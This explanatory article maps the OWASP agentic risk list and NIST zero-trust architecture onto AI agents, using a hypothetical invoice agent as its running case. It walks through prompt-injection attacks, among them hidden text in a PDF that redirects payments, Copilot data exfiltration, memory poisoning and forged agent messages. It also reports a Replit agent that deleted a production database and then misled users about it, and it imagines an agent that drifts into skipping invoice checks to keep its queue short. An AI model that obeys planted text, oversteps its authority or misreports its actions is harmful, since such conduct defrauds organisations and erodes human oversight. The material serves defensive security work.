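# Applying the OWASP agentic risk list and NIST zero-trust architecture to autonomous AI agents

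## What are the two frameworks, and why are they applied to AI agents?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal by calling tools, such as looking up a supplier's record and then ordering a payment. An organisation that gives an agent access to its systems has to decide how much access to allow and what checks to apply. Security practitioners draw on two documents for this. The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications (December 2025) lists ten ways in which agents go wrong. It is published by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit foundation whose volunteers write free guidance on software security. Special Publication 800-207 (August 2020), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, describes a zero-trust architecture. In this architecture, a system decides every request for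 access on evidence and never grants one merely because it comes from inside the company's network.

### How an agent works

A language model on its own only takes in text and puts out text, so it can't open a mailbox. Fairly ordinary software turns it into an agent by running it in a loop. The software gives the model a goal and a list of available tools, with a short description of each. The model then makes a tool call, which is a request to outside software. It does this by producing text in an agreed format that names one tool and fills in the details, such as the number of the supplier to look up. The surrounding program carries out the request, adds the result to the text the model has already received, and runs the model again. The loop repeats until the model produces a final answer instead of another call.

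John Sotiropoulos, who chairs the OWASP list, traces the development of AI agents in *Agentic Security* (2026), a slide deck on NIST's website. The deck starts with chatbots that have little connection to anything else, followed by company chatbots that can look up documents, agents that plan over several steps and keep a memory, and then groups of agents that divide work among themselves.

Many developers connect agents to tools and data through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A vendor that offers its accounting system through MCP doesn't need to write a separate connector for every agent. MCP also lets an agent use tools that strangers run on the internet, which is one reason security people worry about it.

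### Why text can steer an agent

The model chooses each step based on one long sequence of text that contains the developer's instructions, the user's request, the tool descriptions and whatever the tools have returned so far. Markers in the sequence show where each part came from. Developers train models to give the developer's instructions more weight than the rest, but this learned tendency sometimes fails.

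A programmer can send a database a command and a customer's name through separate channels, so the database never runs the name as a command. The language models in common use have no such separation. An email that says "the meeting is on Tuesday" and one that says "forward this thread to the following address" both reach the model as text, and the model has to infer from the wording and the markers that neither is an instruction to follow.

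Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in what a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. The attacker can type the text in directly or leave it somewhere the agent will look. Sotiropoulos lists PDFs, emails and even the output of other agents as hiding places, and points out that a small planted instruction can overturn an agent's whole plan.

### The invoice agent

In a hypothetical case, a mid-sized manufacturer uses an AI agent to handle supplier invoices. The agent reads everything sent to the company's invoice email address, including attachments. Its tools let it fetch those emails, query and update the accounting system, and order payments from the company's bank account. The accounts payable manager owns the agent, meaning she is responsible for what it does. She set it up in a hurry, so it uses her own mailbox access, accounting login and payment key. The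 bank accepts that key for payments of up to €20,000 without a second signature.

TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* notes that many agents inherit the credentials of a person or a system, which leaves gaps in attribution. In the manufacturer's case, the bank's log shows the manager's name beside every payment, whether she or the agent made it.

Suppose a fraudster emails an invoice in the name of a real supplier. The PDF contains a note to whatever software processes it, hidden in white type on the white page, saying that the supplier has changed banks, the record needs updating, and the overdue balance is payable today. The agent fetches the email, as it should, and the mail tool returns the invoice text with the hidden note included. The model continues from this text, which now contains something very like an instruction, and produces a call to change the supplier's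 bank details and then a call to pay. Many models would ignore a note this crude, but nothing in the loop guarantees that they will.

The accounting system received a well-formed request from the usual server with a valid login, and nobody had stolen a password. The agent is what computer security has long called a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that is tricked into using it for someone who lacks it. The fraudster can't move the manufacturer's money directly, but can write to the agent, which has the authority to move it.

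Sotiropoulos gives a version with two agents. A coding assistant holds a powerful access token for GitHub, where many programmers store their code. During a handover, the token leaks to a coordinating agent that should have had few rights. An attacker sends the coordinating agent a crafted request, and it makes a private code repository public or deletes it. This deputy should never have held that authority, whereas the invoice agent needs at least some of its authority to do its job.

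The usual remedy for over-powerful deputies is least privilege, which means giving a subject only the access that its task needs. The invoice agent needs to read purchase orders but not to change a supplier's bank details, and if the company takes that second right away, the fraud above fails at its first step. The right to order payments is harder to remove, because the agent would be of little use without it. OWASP adds a companion principle, least agency, which TechRepublic describes as granting an agent only the minimum autonomy that safe, bounded tasks require. For example, the agent might still prepare each payment but leave the manager to release it. It would have the same access to the accounting system but could take fewer steps alone.

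### The OWASP list

OWASP (2025) dates the list to 9 December 2025, although the full title includes the year 2026. The list describes risks, with examples and suggested mitigations, and is intended as a starting point for builders, defenders and decision-makers. Its codes run from ASI01 (agent goal hijack), which covers the invoice fraud above, to ASI10 (rogue agents).

The Agentic Security Initiative, a group within OWASP's generative AI project, produced the list. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario explain in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that an earlier OWASP list, on applications built around language models, already included "excessive agency", but that the group thought the subject needed deeper treatment. The Top 10 condenses longer documents that the initiative had been releasing since February 2025, including a taxonomy of threats to agents and a guide to modelling those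 threats. OWASP still updates the older list, and OWASP (2026) reports that the newest edition has expanded its cross-references to NIST's work and to the agentic list.

OWASP is not a regulator, and its list has no legal force of its own. The list's weight comes from who worked on it. A NIST researcher reviewed it, but the claim that NIST itself peer-reviewed it is mistaken. That claim probably stems from OWASP's (2025) press release, which said the initiative's expert review board "includes representatives from recognized bodies" and gave NIST and the European Commission as examples. The board consists of named individuals, including Apostol Vassilev, whom Sotiropoulos's slides describe as adversarial AI lead at NIST. Vassilev called the list "technically sound" in the same press release. The slides also name NIST among the many organisations in a public consultation, alongside Airbus,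 JPMorgan and Rentokil. Neither Vassilev's review nor NIST's part in the consultation amounts to a formal review or endorsement by the agency.

### The NIST architecture

NIST Special Publication 800-207, *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), is older than the OWASP list and a different kind of document. Two NIST engineers, a consultant and an official of the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote it for people who design large organisations' networks. It starts from the weakness of the traditional design, in which a firewall guards the edge of the network and anyone who gets past it can move around inside more or less freely. It traces the idea of removing trust inside the network through a US defence project and the Jericho Forum of 2004 to John Kindervag, who coined the phrase "zero trust" while at the research firm Forrester.

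NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* compares a trusted zone to an airport departure area, where everyone is trusted after passing one security checkpoint. Zero trust tries to make that area as small as possible by moving the checkpoint closer to what it protects. It also rejects the assumption that one login entitles a subject to make any number of further requests.

NIST calls the party that asks for access the subject and the thing it asks for the resource. A policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, using the organisation's rules and evidence about the subject, its device and the circumstances. A policy enforcement point between the subject and the resource then carries out that decision by letting the request through or blocking it. The design is based on seven general tenets. In the manufacturer's case, an enforcement point in front of the accounting system would receive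 the agent's request to change a bank account, and a decision point would check whether the agent is allowed to make that change to that account at that moment.

Rose and colleagues did not have language models in mind when they published the zero-trust architecture in August 2020, before agents that call tools were in general use. Their "agent on a laptop" is a small piece of software that passes on a device's requests for access. But their definition of a subject includes applications and "other non-human entities" that request information from resources, so it covers AI agents. It is harder to settle whether the evidence the architecture relies on provides enough information about an AI agent.

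Rose and colleagues state that organisations outside government may use the publication voluntarily, so the manufacturer is free to ignore it. US federal agencies have had less choice. An executive order of May 2021 told them to draw up plans for zero-trust architecture. In January 2022, the acting director of the White House budget office issued *Moving the U.S. Government Toward Zero Trust Cybersecurity Principles* (Young, 2022), which required agencies to meet specific goals by the end of the 2024 fiscal year, in September 2024. Agencies had 30 days to name someone to lead the work and 60 days to submit a plan.

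That memorandum required agencies to meet its own set of goals, arranged according to a model from CISA, but didn't make every recommendation in the NIST publication mandatory. Its identity section is about people. Agency staff must sign in with a phishing-resistant method, such as a government identity card, and agencies must consider at least one signal from the user's device before granting access. A federal office with its own invoice agent could meet those requirements for its entire staff without specifying much about the agent.

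### Why practitioners combine them

The two documents serve different needs, and the manufacturer would want both. If it installs only the NIST architecture, the agent gets its own identity, and every request it makes to the accounting system or the bank goes through an enforcement point. The fraudulent payment may well be approved anyway, because the agent is entitled to pay suppliers, the amount is under the limit, and the request contains no sign of the white text that prompted it. Sotiropoulos warns that an agent can use legitimate tools in harmful sequences that stay "in policy".

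Suppose instead that the company reads only the OWASP list. It learns that planted text can redirect the agent and that borrowed credentials are dangerous, and it has a set of suggested mitigations, but it still has to decide which component of its systems should apply them, and where. If it only adds a line to the agent's instructions warning it about suspicious invoices, the defence is more text in the same stream as the attack.

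The two frameworks are more useful to the company together. The OWASP list gives it a reason to distrust a payment that follows a change of bank details, and the NIST architecture gives it an enforcement point, where a rule can hold such payments until the manager has telephoned the supplier. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) build on the same idea in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. They treat the agent as a subject in NIST's sense and move the enforcement point to the tool call. They also distinguish access control, which governs what data an agent may reach, from "action control", which governs, among other things, what it may do with its tools when it acts. They coined the second term, which is not yet standard, but this kind of control matters most for an agent with a payment key.

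Sotiropoulos and NIST both say that one kind of defence is not enough. Discussing an attack that made Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data with its victim's permissions, Sotiropoulos writes that zero trust "still matters but alone is not enough", and asks for content checks and monitoring of use as well. In October 2026, NIST staff published ten design tenets for systems that manage agents' identities. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports NIST's position that "guardrails alone are insufficient". Guardrails are the filters and instructions meant to keep a model's behaviour within bounds. NIST says that stopping a confused deputy takes several measures at once, including least privilege and access decisions that follow fixed rules. It also acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet.

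Those tenets use "super intelligence" where earlier NIST publications use "artificial intelligence". Only the wording has changed. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to adopt the new term, and MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that the order defines it to cover the same technologies as the existing statutory definition of AI.

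## What are the ten OWASP risks, and how was the list made?

The forged invoice is a case of agent goal hijack, the first of OWASP's ten risks. The fraud also required the agent to hold the manager's payment key and have a tool that could use it, and those weaknesses come under other entries. Because a single failure can easily fall under two or three entries, the list works better as a set of questions to ask about an agent than as a way to classify failures.

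The risk names vary slightly between OWASP's publications. OWASP's press release calls the first risk "Agent Behavior Hijacking", and Sotiropoulos uses "memory & context injection" on one slide and "poisoning" on another. The codes stay the same, so they are safer to cite.

### Hijacked goals, misused tools and borrowed authority

In agent goal hijack (ASI01), an attacker plants text that the agent mistakes for a statement of what its user wants, so the agent's plan serves the attacker instead. LatticeFlow AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, lists deceptive tool outputs and forged messages from other agents among the ways to plant such text. In Sotiropoulos's example, someone asks Microsoft's Copilot assistant to summarise an email thread. A hidden passage in the thread requests the full conversation and its earlier attachments, and the assistant starts to compile and send them without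 the victim having to click on anything.

To counter this, Sotiropoulos recommends cleaning inputs, "intent firewalls" and signed goals. A signature would presumably let the surrounding program check that a goal came from someone with the right to set it. Descope, which sells identity software, quotes OWASP as also recommending least privilege and human approval for actions that change the goal. In the manufacturer's case, the approval step works only if some component detects that "record this invoice" has turned into "change the bank details and pay". A model that treats the hidden note as part of its task may not flag any change, so the check has to run outside the model.

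Tool misuse and exploitation (ASI02) can happen even when the agent's original goal is unchanged. The agent chooses a tool and its inputs without strong constraints, and an attacker influences that choice through ambiguous or planted content, so the agent does damage with tools it is authorised to use. Sotiropoulos describes an MCP tool that accepts plain-language requests, such as one to clean out old items and summarise the result. An attacker supplies input that makes valid records look old. The agent deletes them, then emails the summary and the affected data to an outside address.

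The invoice agent could go wrong in much the same way. Suppose the manager asks it to remove duplicate invoices, and a fraudster has sent invoices with the same numbers as a competitor's. The agent deletes the competitor's genuine invoices. Nobody has hijacked the agent's goal, because the manager did ask it to remove duplicates.

For ASI02, Sotiropoulos's slides suggest strict tool scopes, sandboxing (running a tool in an isolated environment) and approval of individual actions. Descope quotes another OWASP measure, temporary credentials that expire immediately after use. These limit what a thief can do with a stolen one, but they wouldn't have protected the competitor's invoices, because the agent would have obtained a new credential for the deletion, as for any other job. A narrower delete tool might have protected them. If it had accepted only invoices whose supplier, number and amount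 all matched another record, the fraudster's trick would have failed whatever the model concluded.

Identity and privilege abuse (ASI03) covers agents that have more authority than they should. Agents often reuse a person's or a service's credentials found in their context, memory or tool results. They may then carry those credentials into another task or pass them to another agent, letting someone with few rights use them. The security company PointGuard AI, in *OWASP ASI03*, attributes this to a mismatch between agents and identity systems that assume a human user. In one pattern it describes, a manager agent with wide access gives a worker agent all of that access for a narrow job. In another, an agent keeps session data in memory, where a later session can misuse it.

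The invoice agent has this problem even without an attacker, because it uses the manager's logins. OWASP's remedy, as Descope quotes it, is to give each agent its own identity and issue short-lived tokens with a narrow scope for each task. Sotiropoulos adds continuous authorisation and tokens that work only within one workflow. A draft of the entry that contributor Kellen Carl revised before publication suggests fetching a credential from a secure store for one specific action and never keeping it in the agent's memory. The manufacturer could give the agent a token that reads one supplier's purchase orders for ten minutes. If the agent then follows the hidden note and tries to change that supplier's bank account, the accounting system will reject the call.

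In the original fraud, the planted text changes the agent's goal (ASI01), the borrowed logins make the new goal achievable (ASI03), and the agent reaches it through ordinary calls to the accounting and payment tools (ASI02). TechRepublic describes a similar sequence that starts with goal hijack and tool misuse and continues to cascading failures and people trusting the agent too much. An organisation can stop the attack at any step, but some steps are easier to block than others. The manufacturer can't control what strangers write in PDFs, but it can change which logins the agent holds right away.

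### Outside components, generated code and memory

Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities (ASI04) arise because agents load outside components while running, including tools, collections of prompts, MCP servers and "agent cards", the files that describe one agent to another. The agent does little to verify these components, so any hidden behaviour in them looks like a normal part of its task. Suppose the manufacturer connects its agent to a stranger's currency converter through MCP. An update changes the tool's description to say that every conversion request must include the supplier's bank details. The agent includes them because it assumes the converter needs them.

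Sotiropoulos's own example is closer to ASI01. An attacker crafts metadata or parameters that make a GitHub tool return text suggesting follow-up actions. The agent treats the text as guidance and carries out those actions with its own credentials. This could be classed as a supply chain problem, based on the tool, or as a goal hijack, based on the text it returned.

For ASI04 he recommends signed manifests, pinned versions, sandboxes for third-party MCP tools, and inventories of the components in an AI system. Pinning keeps the agent on a version someone has reviewed, which would have stopped the converter's update. Descope's table gives another OWASP measure, mutual authentication, in which both sides prove their identity with certificates. This protects against an impostor's server, but the stranger who runs the converter could pass the check with a genuine certificate and still steal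 the bank details.

Microsoft defines unexpected code execution (ASI05) as turning code that an agent writes or invokes into "unintended execution, compromise, or escape". For example, planted text can influence a script that an agent with a coding tool writes in response to a request, and the agent then runs the script without strong validation. In Sotiropoulos's example, an agent called Auto-GPT visits an attacker's web page that tells it to download and run a script. The agent runs the script in a container, which should isolate it from the rest of the computer, but configuration mistakes let the script escape. OWASP recommends human approval before code runs with elevated rights, and limits on which roles may take which actions. The invoice agent has no tool for running code, so the manufacturer can set this entry aside unless it later wants the agent to write its own scripts for reading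 awkward spreadsheets.

Memory and context poisoning (ASI06) makes an attack last longer. An agent may keep summaries, retrieved documents or notes from earlier tasks, and an attacker who gets false content into that store can affect tasks unrelated to the original message. Sotiropoulos cites an attack on Google's Gemini assistant in which planted text led to wrong answers weeks later.

For example, the fraudster's PDF might only tell the agent to remember that a supplier has moved to a new bank, without requesting a payment. The agent saves the note, and someone deletes the suspicious email. A month later, the supplier sends a genuine invoice, and the agent pays it into the fraudster's account. Checking the genuine invoice for hidden text would not reveal the fraud.

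OWASP's mitigations include isolating and encrypting memory, validating content before the agent stores it, and accepting content only from authenticated and curated sources. Encryption keeps outsiders from altering the store directly, but in this case the agent writes the false note itself. Validation matters most here, such as a rule that bank details never go into memory and always come from the accounting system. Sotiropoulos expects the problem to grow because developers increasingly adapt agents by adding to their memory instead of retraining the model. These changes happen while the agent is running, outside the controlled pipeline used for training.

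### Failures between agents

Insecure inter-agent communication (ASI07) concerns messages between agents that an attacker can forge, alter or replay. The agents exchange plans and results without checking who sent a message or whether it changed on the way. An attacker might register a fake agent with a copy of a real agent's description, and the other agents would then start sending it their instructions.

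The invoice agent works alone, so ASI07 matters only if the manufacturer adds a second agent, say one in the warehouse that confirms deliveries. An attacker could then record a genuine "goods received" message and send it again to get a second payment released. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI07* recommends mutual authentication, signed messages and nonces, numbers that a sender uses only once, so that a copied message fails. It also recommends pinning agents to one protocol version and keeping registries of agents with signed cards. PointGuard AI sells a gateway that does several of these things, but signing and nonces are long established in network security and the advice doesn't depend on its product.

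A signature doesn't show that a message's content makes sense. If a hijacked warehouse agent confirms a delivery that never happened, its signature will still be valid. Sotiropoulos's definition of ASI07 therefore also includes a lack of "semantic validation", which means checking the message's content. In this example, the check could compare the confirmation with the carrier's own delivery record.

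Cascading failures (ASI08) occur when one fault, which can be an attack or a mistake, spreads through connected agents and does more harm at each step. Sotiropoulos gives the example of a security agent that mistakes harmless network traffic for a coordinated attack. Other agents trust the alert, follow their automated procedures and shut systems down, so the organisation causes its own outage. Something similar could happen at the manufacturer if the invoice agent misread €1,200.00 as €120,000, a forecasting agent reported a cash shortage, and a purchasing agent cancelled orders for steel.

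The mitigations are throttling, rate limiting and separating agents into segments. They limit how far the misreading spreads before a person sees it, but none of them prevents it. For instance, the purchasing agent could be allowed to cancel no more than one order a day without asking.

### Trusting people and rogue agents

Human-agent trust exploitation (ASI09) occurs when a person approves something harmful because an agent made it look safe. The attacker feeds the agent misleading material, and the agent repeats it in a confident summary that the person accepts. In Sotiropoulos's example, a poisoned memory entry influences an assistant's verification of a supplier payment. The assistant reports that the payment is safe because "policy requirements were verified", and a finance employee approves the fraudulent payment.

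This risk weakens human approval, which OWASP recommends as a mitigation for goal hijack, tool misuse and code execution. Approval works only if the human has some basis for judgement besides the agent's own account. Sotiropoulos's summary of key mitigations contains nothing aimed specifically at this over-trust, although keeping logs that show where information came from would help. If the manager's approval screen shows only the agent's summary and a button, she will probably press the button. Showing her the old and new bank accounts side by side, with the supplier's telephone number from last year's contract, would give her something to check.

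Rogue agents (ASI10) deviate from their intended purpose and act like an insider threat, a trusted employee who has turned against the company. Sotiropoulos lists repeated injections, compromised components and "behavioural drift" as causes. His example is a coding agent on the Replit platform that made up a maintenance task, deleted a production database and then gave misleading answers about the deletion. Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe rogue agents in terms of misalignment, concealment and self-directed action.

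An agent can go rogue without an attacker, whereas goal hijack (ASI01) always involves one. Suppose the manager tells the invoice agent to keep the queue of unpaid invoices short. Over several months, the agent starts to overlook small mismatches between invoices and purchase orders because doing so shortens the queue. No attacker caused this, so an investigator won't find a malicious email, and filtering the agent's inputs would have made no difference.

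The distinction between a hijacked goal and a rogue agent is less clear when an attack starts the trouble. Sotiropoulos's list of causes includes repeated injections, which suggests some overlap, and Microsoft's definition also covers both drifting and compromised agents. If removing the attacker's text would correct the agent's behaviour, the problem can reasonably be treated as a hijacked goal. If the behaviour continues anyway, it belongs under ASI10, or under ASI06 if the text has been stored in memory. For rogue agents, Sotiropoulos recommends watching for drift, unexpected tool use and new communication partners. The manufacturer would have to know the agent's normal rate of mismatches to notice a change.

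### How least agency differs from least privilege

Several of these mitigations limit what an agent may do on its own without changing what it can access. This is the idea behind least agency. In *Least Privilege Is Not Enough for AI Agents. You Need Least Agency*, The Nexus Guard distinguishes least privilege, which limits what an agent can access, from least agency, which limits how freely it can act on that access without checking back. For example, an agent meant to send out meeting notes may have permission to send email, but the same permission lets it write to everyone in the address book.

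Finer permissions could narrow that gap by limiting the agent to people who attended the meeting, so the two principles partly overlap. But permissions usually describe which actions are allowed, not who should initiate them. The invoice agent needs to be able to pay suppliers, and the bank's €20,000 limit applies whether the manager has considered the payment or the agent initiated it on its own. Least agency adds conditions, for example that the agent may pay on its own only when the supplier's bank details have not changed for 90 days.

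ThreatLocker, another security company, explains the OWASP principle as avoiding unnecessary autonomy, particularly where agentic behaviour adds no value. This can mean not using an agent for a step at all, which goes further than requiring approval before the agent acts. For example, an ordinary program can compare an invoice total with a purchase order by subtraction, and it won't follow instructions hidden in a PDF. The manufacturer might keep the language model for reading untidy invoices and remove it from every later step.

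To apply least agency, Carl's draft recommends a queue for human sign-off on irreversible or high-impact actions, such as large payments. It acknowledges that this creates friction and slows automated processes. If a company sends every payment to the queue, the agent only prepares payments for people to approve.

### Zero-trust ideas in OWASP's guidance

OWASP's guidance on privilege abuse (ASI03) comes closest to NIST's architecture. The Nexus Guard reports that it calls for a central policy engine to authorise each action. NIST calls this engine a policy decision point, and something between the agent and its tools would have to act as the enforcement point. Sotiropoulos's "continuous authorisation" also matches NIST's view that one login does not cover all later requests. PointGuard AI lists the NIST publication as further reading for ASI07.

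Sotiropoulos mentions zero trust when he discusses the Copilot attack, and he wants to add measures to it, including separation of duties, which means that no single party can complete a sensitive task alone. This is an old rule in accounts departments, where the person who enters a new supplier isn't supposed to be the person who pays it. The manufacturer broke this rule when it gave one agent both tools.

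Some of the risks on the list have no obvious counterpart in a system of access decisions. A policy engine can decide whether an agent may read its memory, but it needs other evidence to determine whether a note in that memory is true. OWASP also advises distrusting the content an agent reads and stores, and to some extent the agent's own explanations. Steve Wilson, who founded the older OWASP list for language model applications, makes a similar argument in OWASP's September 2026 announcement. He argues that security must assume AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, and must put enforceable controls around what it can access, decide and do.

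### How OWASP compiled the list

According to OWASP's press release, the list took more than a year of research and review, with input from over 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology providers. Sotiropoulos and colleagues say the public draft received thousands of comments, and they present the entries as a response to incidents. They name an incident for six of the ten entries, such as the Copilot attack for ASI01, but none for privilege abuse, insecure communication, cascading failures or human trust.

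Some of the drafting took place in public on GitHub. Ken Huang wrote an initial version of ASI03, Carl revised it, and Keren Katz, one of the list's leaders, commented on the text. When Katz asked whether a hijack could only come from a third-party tool, Carl added first-party and other "trusted" context as possible sources. Carl also removed the attack scenarios to shorten the entry, and Katz asked for them back. These careful edits by people who knew the subject probably improved the entry, but they didn't measure how often privilege abuse happens or how much damage it does.

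Neither the press release nor the launch post explains how OWASP ranked the entries, so there is no stated basis for concluding that goal hijack is worse than tool misuse, or that rogue agents matter least. Auth0, which makes login software, nevertheless presents the list as running from most critical to least.

Sotiropoulos's slides also suggest that no single ranking suits every agent. He divides agents into eight kinds of deployment and names the entries to focus on for each. For an assistant that stays inside a vendor's product, these are ASI01, ASI06 and ASI09. For networks of agents that cross organisational boundaries, which he rates the most dangerous, he puts ASI07 and ASI08 first and leaves out ASI01. For a single agent that a company builds for itself, like the manufacturer's, he lists every entry except ASI04, ASI07 and ASI08. If the manufacturer connected its agent to third-party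 MCP tools, ASI04 would become the top priority.

OWASP does not appear to have revised the list since December 2025. In August 2026, the list's page still showed the original publication date, and the September announcement mentions the agentic list but not a new edition.

### What OWASP did differently in its 2026 LLM list

OWASP used a more explicit method for the new edition of its older list, the Top 10 for LLM Applications, which covers software built around large language models. OWASP published the edition on 4 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. For the first time, it compared the community's vote with a collection of recorded incidents, which Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) puts at 7,714.

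ReversingLabs, a software security company, reports that the vote counted for three-quarters and the incident data for one quarter. OWASP confirmed in its September announcement that the project tested expert opinion against thousands of incidents, but did not give the weights. According to ReversingLabs, the project leaders reasoned that the list is a consensus product and that one noisy year of data could wrongly override practitioners' collective judgement. They considered a one-quarter weight enough for the incident data to move an entry by a tier where it differed widely from practitioners' perception.

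A simple weighted average shows what such a split does, assuming for illustration that each risk gets a score between 0 and 1 from each source:

total = 0.75 × vote + 0.25 × incidents

If risk A scores 0.9 in the vote and 0.2 in the incident data, its total is 0.725. Risk B, with scores of 0.7 and 0.9, totals 0.75 and ranks above A. If B had scored 0.6 in the vote, its total would have been 0.675, below A's. The incident data reverses the practitioners' ranking of two risks only when the gap between their incident scores is more than three times the gap between their vote scores, so a sizable error in the vote can go uncorrected.

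Prompt injection shows how much the weighting matters. It came first again despite relatively few recorded incidents, and Invicti's headline claims that the top risk "almost didn't make it". Practitioners may worry about it too much, or incident records may miss it. If the manufacturer lost €18,000 to the forged invoice, its bank would probably record a payment fraud, and the white text in the PDF might never be discovered. Neither the vote nor the incident data measures risk directly. Advait Patel, a security engineer quoted by ReversingLabs, makes the general point that the vote captures what practitioners are worried about, while incidents show what has caused harm.

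The vote and the data agreed most clearly on excessive agency, according to Michael Bargury, who sits on the agentic list's review board and whose company, Zenity, supports the project. That entry rose from sixth place in the 2025 edition to third. PointGuard AI describes ASI03 as the agentic successor to excessive agency, so the result gives some indirect support for prioritizing the risk of overly powerful agents. It doesn't validate the whole agentic list, and OWASP hasn't announced a similar exercise for the ten agentic risks.

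### Turning the list into controls

Cisco, in the report on its own AI security framework, criticises the agentic list as narrow and hard to turn into controls. The list is narrow, but any list of ten probably would be, and OWASP has a longer taxonomy of threats for readers who need more. Cisco's Hyrum Anderson, who sat on the list's review board, called it a "thoroughly validated foundation" in OWASP's press release, so Cisco's staff don't all seem to agree about it.

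The second complaint matters more in practice. "Strict tool scopes" is good advice, but an auditor can't test the invoice agent against it until someone has written down which tools, fields and limits apply. LatticeFlow AI has tried to do this for the whole list. It derives 41 controls from the ten risks, four of them for goal hijack, and links controls to evaluations that an agent can pass or fail. This is one company's interpretation, and another might well derive 30 controls or 60. Whether an agent passed would also depend on how hard the evaluation's designers tried to fool it.

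OWASP has since moved in the same direction, though not necessarily because of Cisco's criticism. In September 2026 it highlighted a crosswalk between its guidance and established security and compliance frameworks. It also announced that it had been given the Agent Control Standard, which is meant to extend its guidance towards enforcement while an agent is running. The manufacturer would still need a control about as specific as "the payment tool rejects any account number that the accounting system has held for less than 90 days, unless the manager has recorded a telephone check".

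## What does NIST zero trust require when the one asking for access is an AI agent?

A rule such as "reject any bank account added in the last 90 days" only helps the manufacturer if some component applies it to every payment and has the evidence to do so. NIST's zero-trust architecture provides the component, but the evidence is harder to obtain because Rose and colleagues' examples mostly involve employees, and an AI agent has no laptop of its own and no working hours.

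### The seven tenets

Rose and colleagues define the architecture by seven tenets, which they present as ideals that an organisation may not fully meet. In shortened form:

1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource.
2. The organisation secures all communication, wherever on the network it takes place.
3. The organisation grants access to individual resources for one session at a time.
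4. A dynamic policy determines access. It uses the observable state of the subject's identity, the application and the requesting device, and may also use behaviour and surroundings.
5. The organisation monitors the integrity and security of all the devices and software it owns or works with.
6. Authentication (establishing who the subject is) and authorisation (deciding what it may do) are dynamic, and the system enforces both strictly before it allows access.
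7. The organisation collects as much information as it can about its devices, network and communications, and uses it to improve security.

Microsoft is the source of a shorter list often credited to NIST's publication (verify explicitly, use least privilege, assume breach). The earliest source for the three together appears to be a blog post of 23 October 2019, in which Microsoft (2019) announced a white paper on zero trust. In a later copy of the paper, Microsoft (2020) numbers them as guiding principles, and Microsoft's *Introduction to Zero Trust* still describes them as the basis of the company's own approach. Rose and colleagues had released the first draft of the NIST publication a month before the blog post, on 23 September 2019.

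The mistake is understandable because the ideas overlap. Rose and colleagues also assume that an attacker is already on the network, and their third tenet includes granting only the privileges a task needs. But a company that checked its agent against only the three slogans could easily skip work the tenets require, such as listing every resource the agent can reach.

### One request through the architecture

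Suppose the manufacturer has given the invoice agent (the subject) its own identity, and the agent sends a request to change a supplier's bank details in the accounting system (the resource). The policy enforcement point, a gateway in front of that system, forwards the request to the policy decision point.

Rose and colleagues divide the decision point into two parts. The policy engine decides whether to grant access and logs the decision. The policy administrator carries out the decision by telling the gateway to open or close the connection, and creates any credential the session needs. If the engine approves, the agent's request goes through to the accounting system. The gateway keeps monitoring the connection, and the administrator can tell the gateway to close it after a time-out or a security alert.

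These components communicate over a control plane, which is separate from the data plane that carries invoices and payments. This separation helps protect against prompt injection because, even if the hidden note in the PDF influences the model, it can't influence a policy engine that receives neither the PDF nor the model's account of it.

The design works only if the agent has no other route to the resource. The agent now holds the manager's payment key and could call the bank directly, so the manufacturer would need to move the key into the gateway. The company can't install a gateway inside the bank. For outside services like this, Rose and colleagues recommend basing policy on the requester's identity.

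The gateway also can't control what happens past it. If it only decides whether the agent may connect to the accounting system, it can't let the agent look up a purchase order without also letting it change bank details. The manufacturer needs a gateway that can distinguish those two requests.

The policy engine first needs a record of the agent. Rose and colleagues tell organisations to start with a survey of their subjects, including service accounts, which are logins for software. They warn that an engine with incomplete information will usually refuse legitimate requests. The invoice agent creates the opposite problem. It uses the manager's logins, so the engine would treat its requests as hers and approve them. Once the agent has its own identity, the manufacturer shouldn't simply add it to the "accounts staff" group. Rose and colleagues advise assigning privileges to each subject individually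 rather than just by role.

The manufacturer couldn't have bought all this as one product in 2020. Rose and colleagues surveyed vendors at the time and found that none offered a complete solution and that the market wasn't mature enough for widespread adoption. For a later practice guide, NIST and 24 collaborators built zero-trust architectures from commercially available technology.

### How the policy engine decides

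Rose and colleagues call the engine's decision process the trust algorithm. It takes five kinds of input, and the invoice agent's request to change bank details can illustrate them.

| Input | What it contains | Example for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Access request | The resource wanted, and details of the requesting software | A change to one supplier's bank details, from an approved program |
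| Subject database | The subject's identity, attributes and privileges, and sometimes its past behaviour | The agent's identity and its right to update supplier records |
| Asset database | The known state of each device, for comparison with its observed state | A fully patched company server |
| Resource requirements | The minimum conditions for access to this resource | A recorded telephone check before any change of bank details |
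| Threat intelligence | Information about current attacks and malware, usually from an outside service | No alerts about this server |

In this example, the telephone check is the only safeguard against the fraud. Rose and colleagues say the people responsible for the data and for the business process should both help write the resource requirements. Here the accounts payable manager has to be involved, because a network engineer may not know that a new bank account is a warning sign.

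The engine can combine the inputs in two ways. A criteria-based algorithm grants access only if the request meets every condition. A score-based algorithm adds up weighted values for each source of evidence and grants access if the total is above a threshold. If the score is too low, the engine can refuse the request or reduce the subject's privileges, for example by allowing it to read a file but not change it.

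Rose and colleagues don't give a formula for the score. A simple version, with invented weights and values between 0 and 1, could be:

score = 0.4 × identity + 0.2 × device + 0.2 × time and place + 0.2 × behaviour

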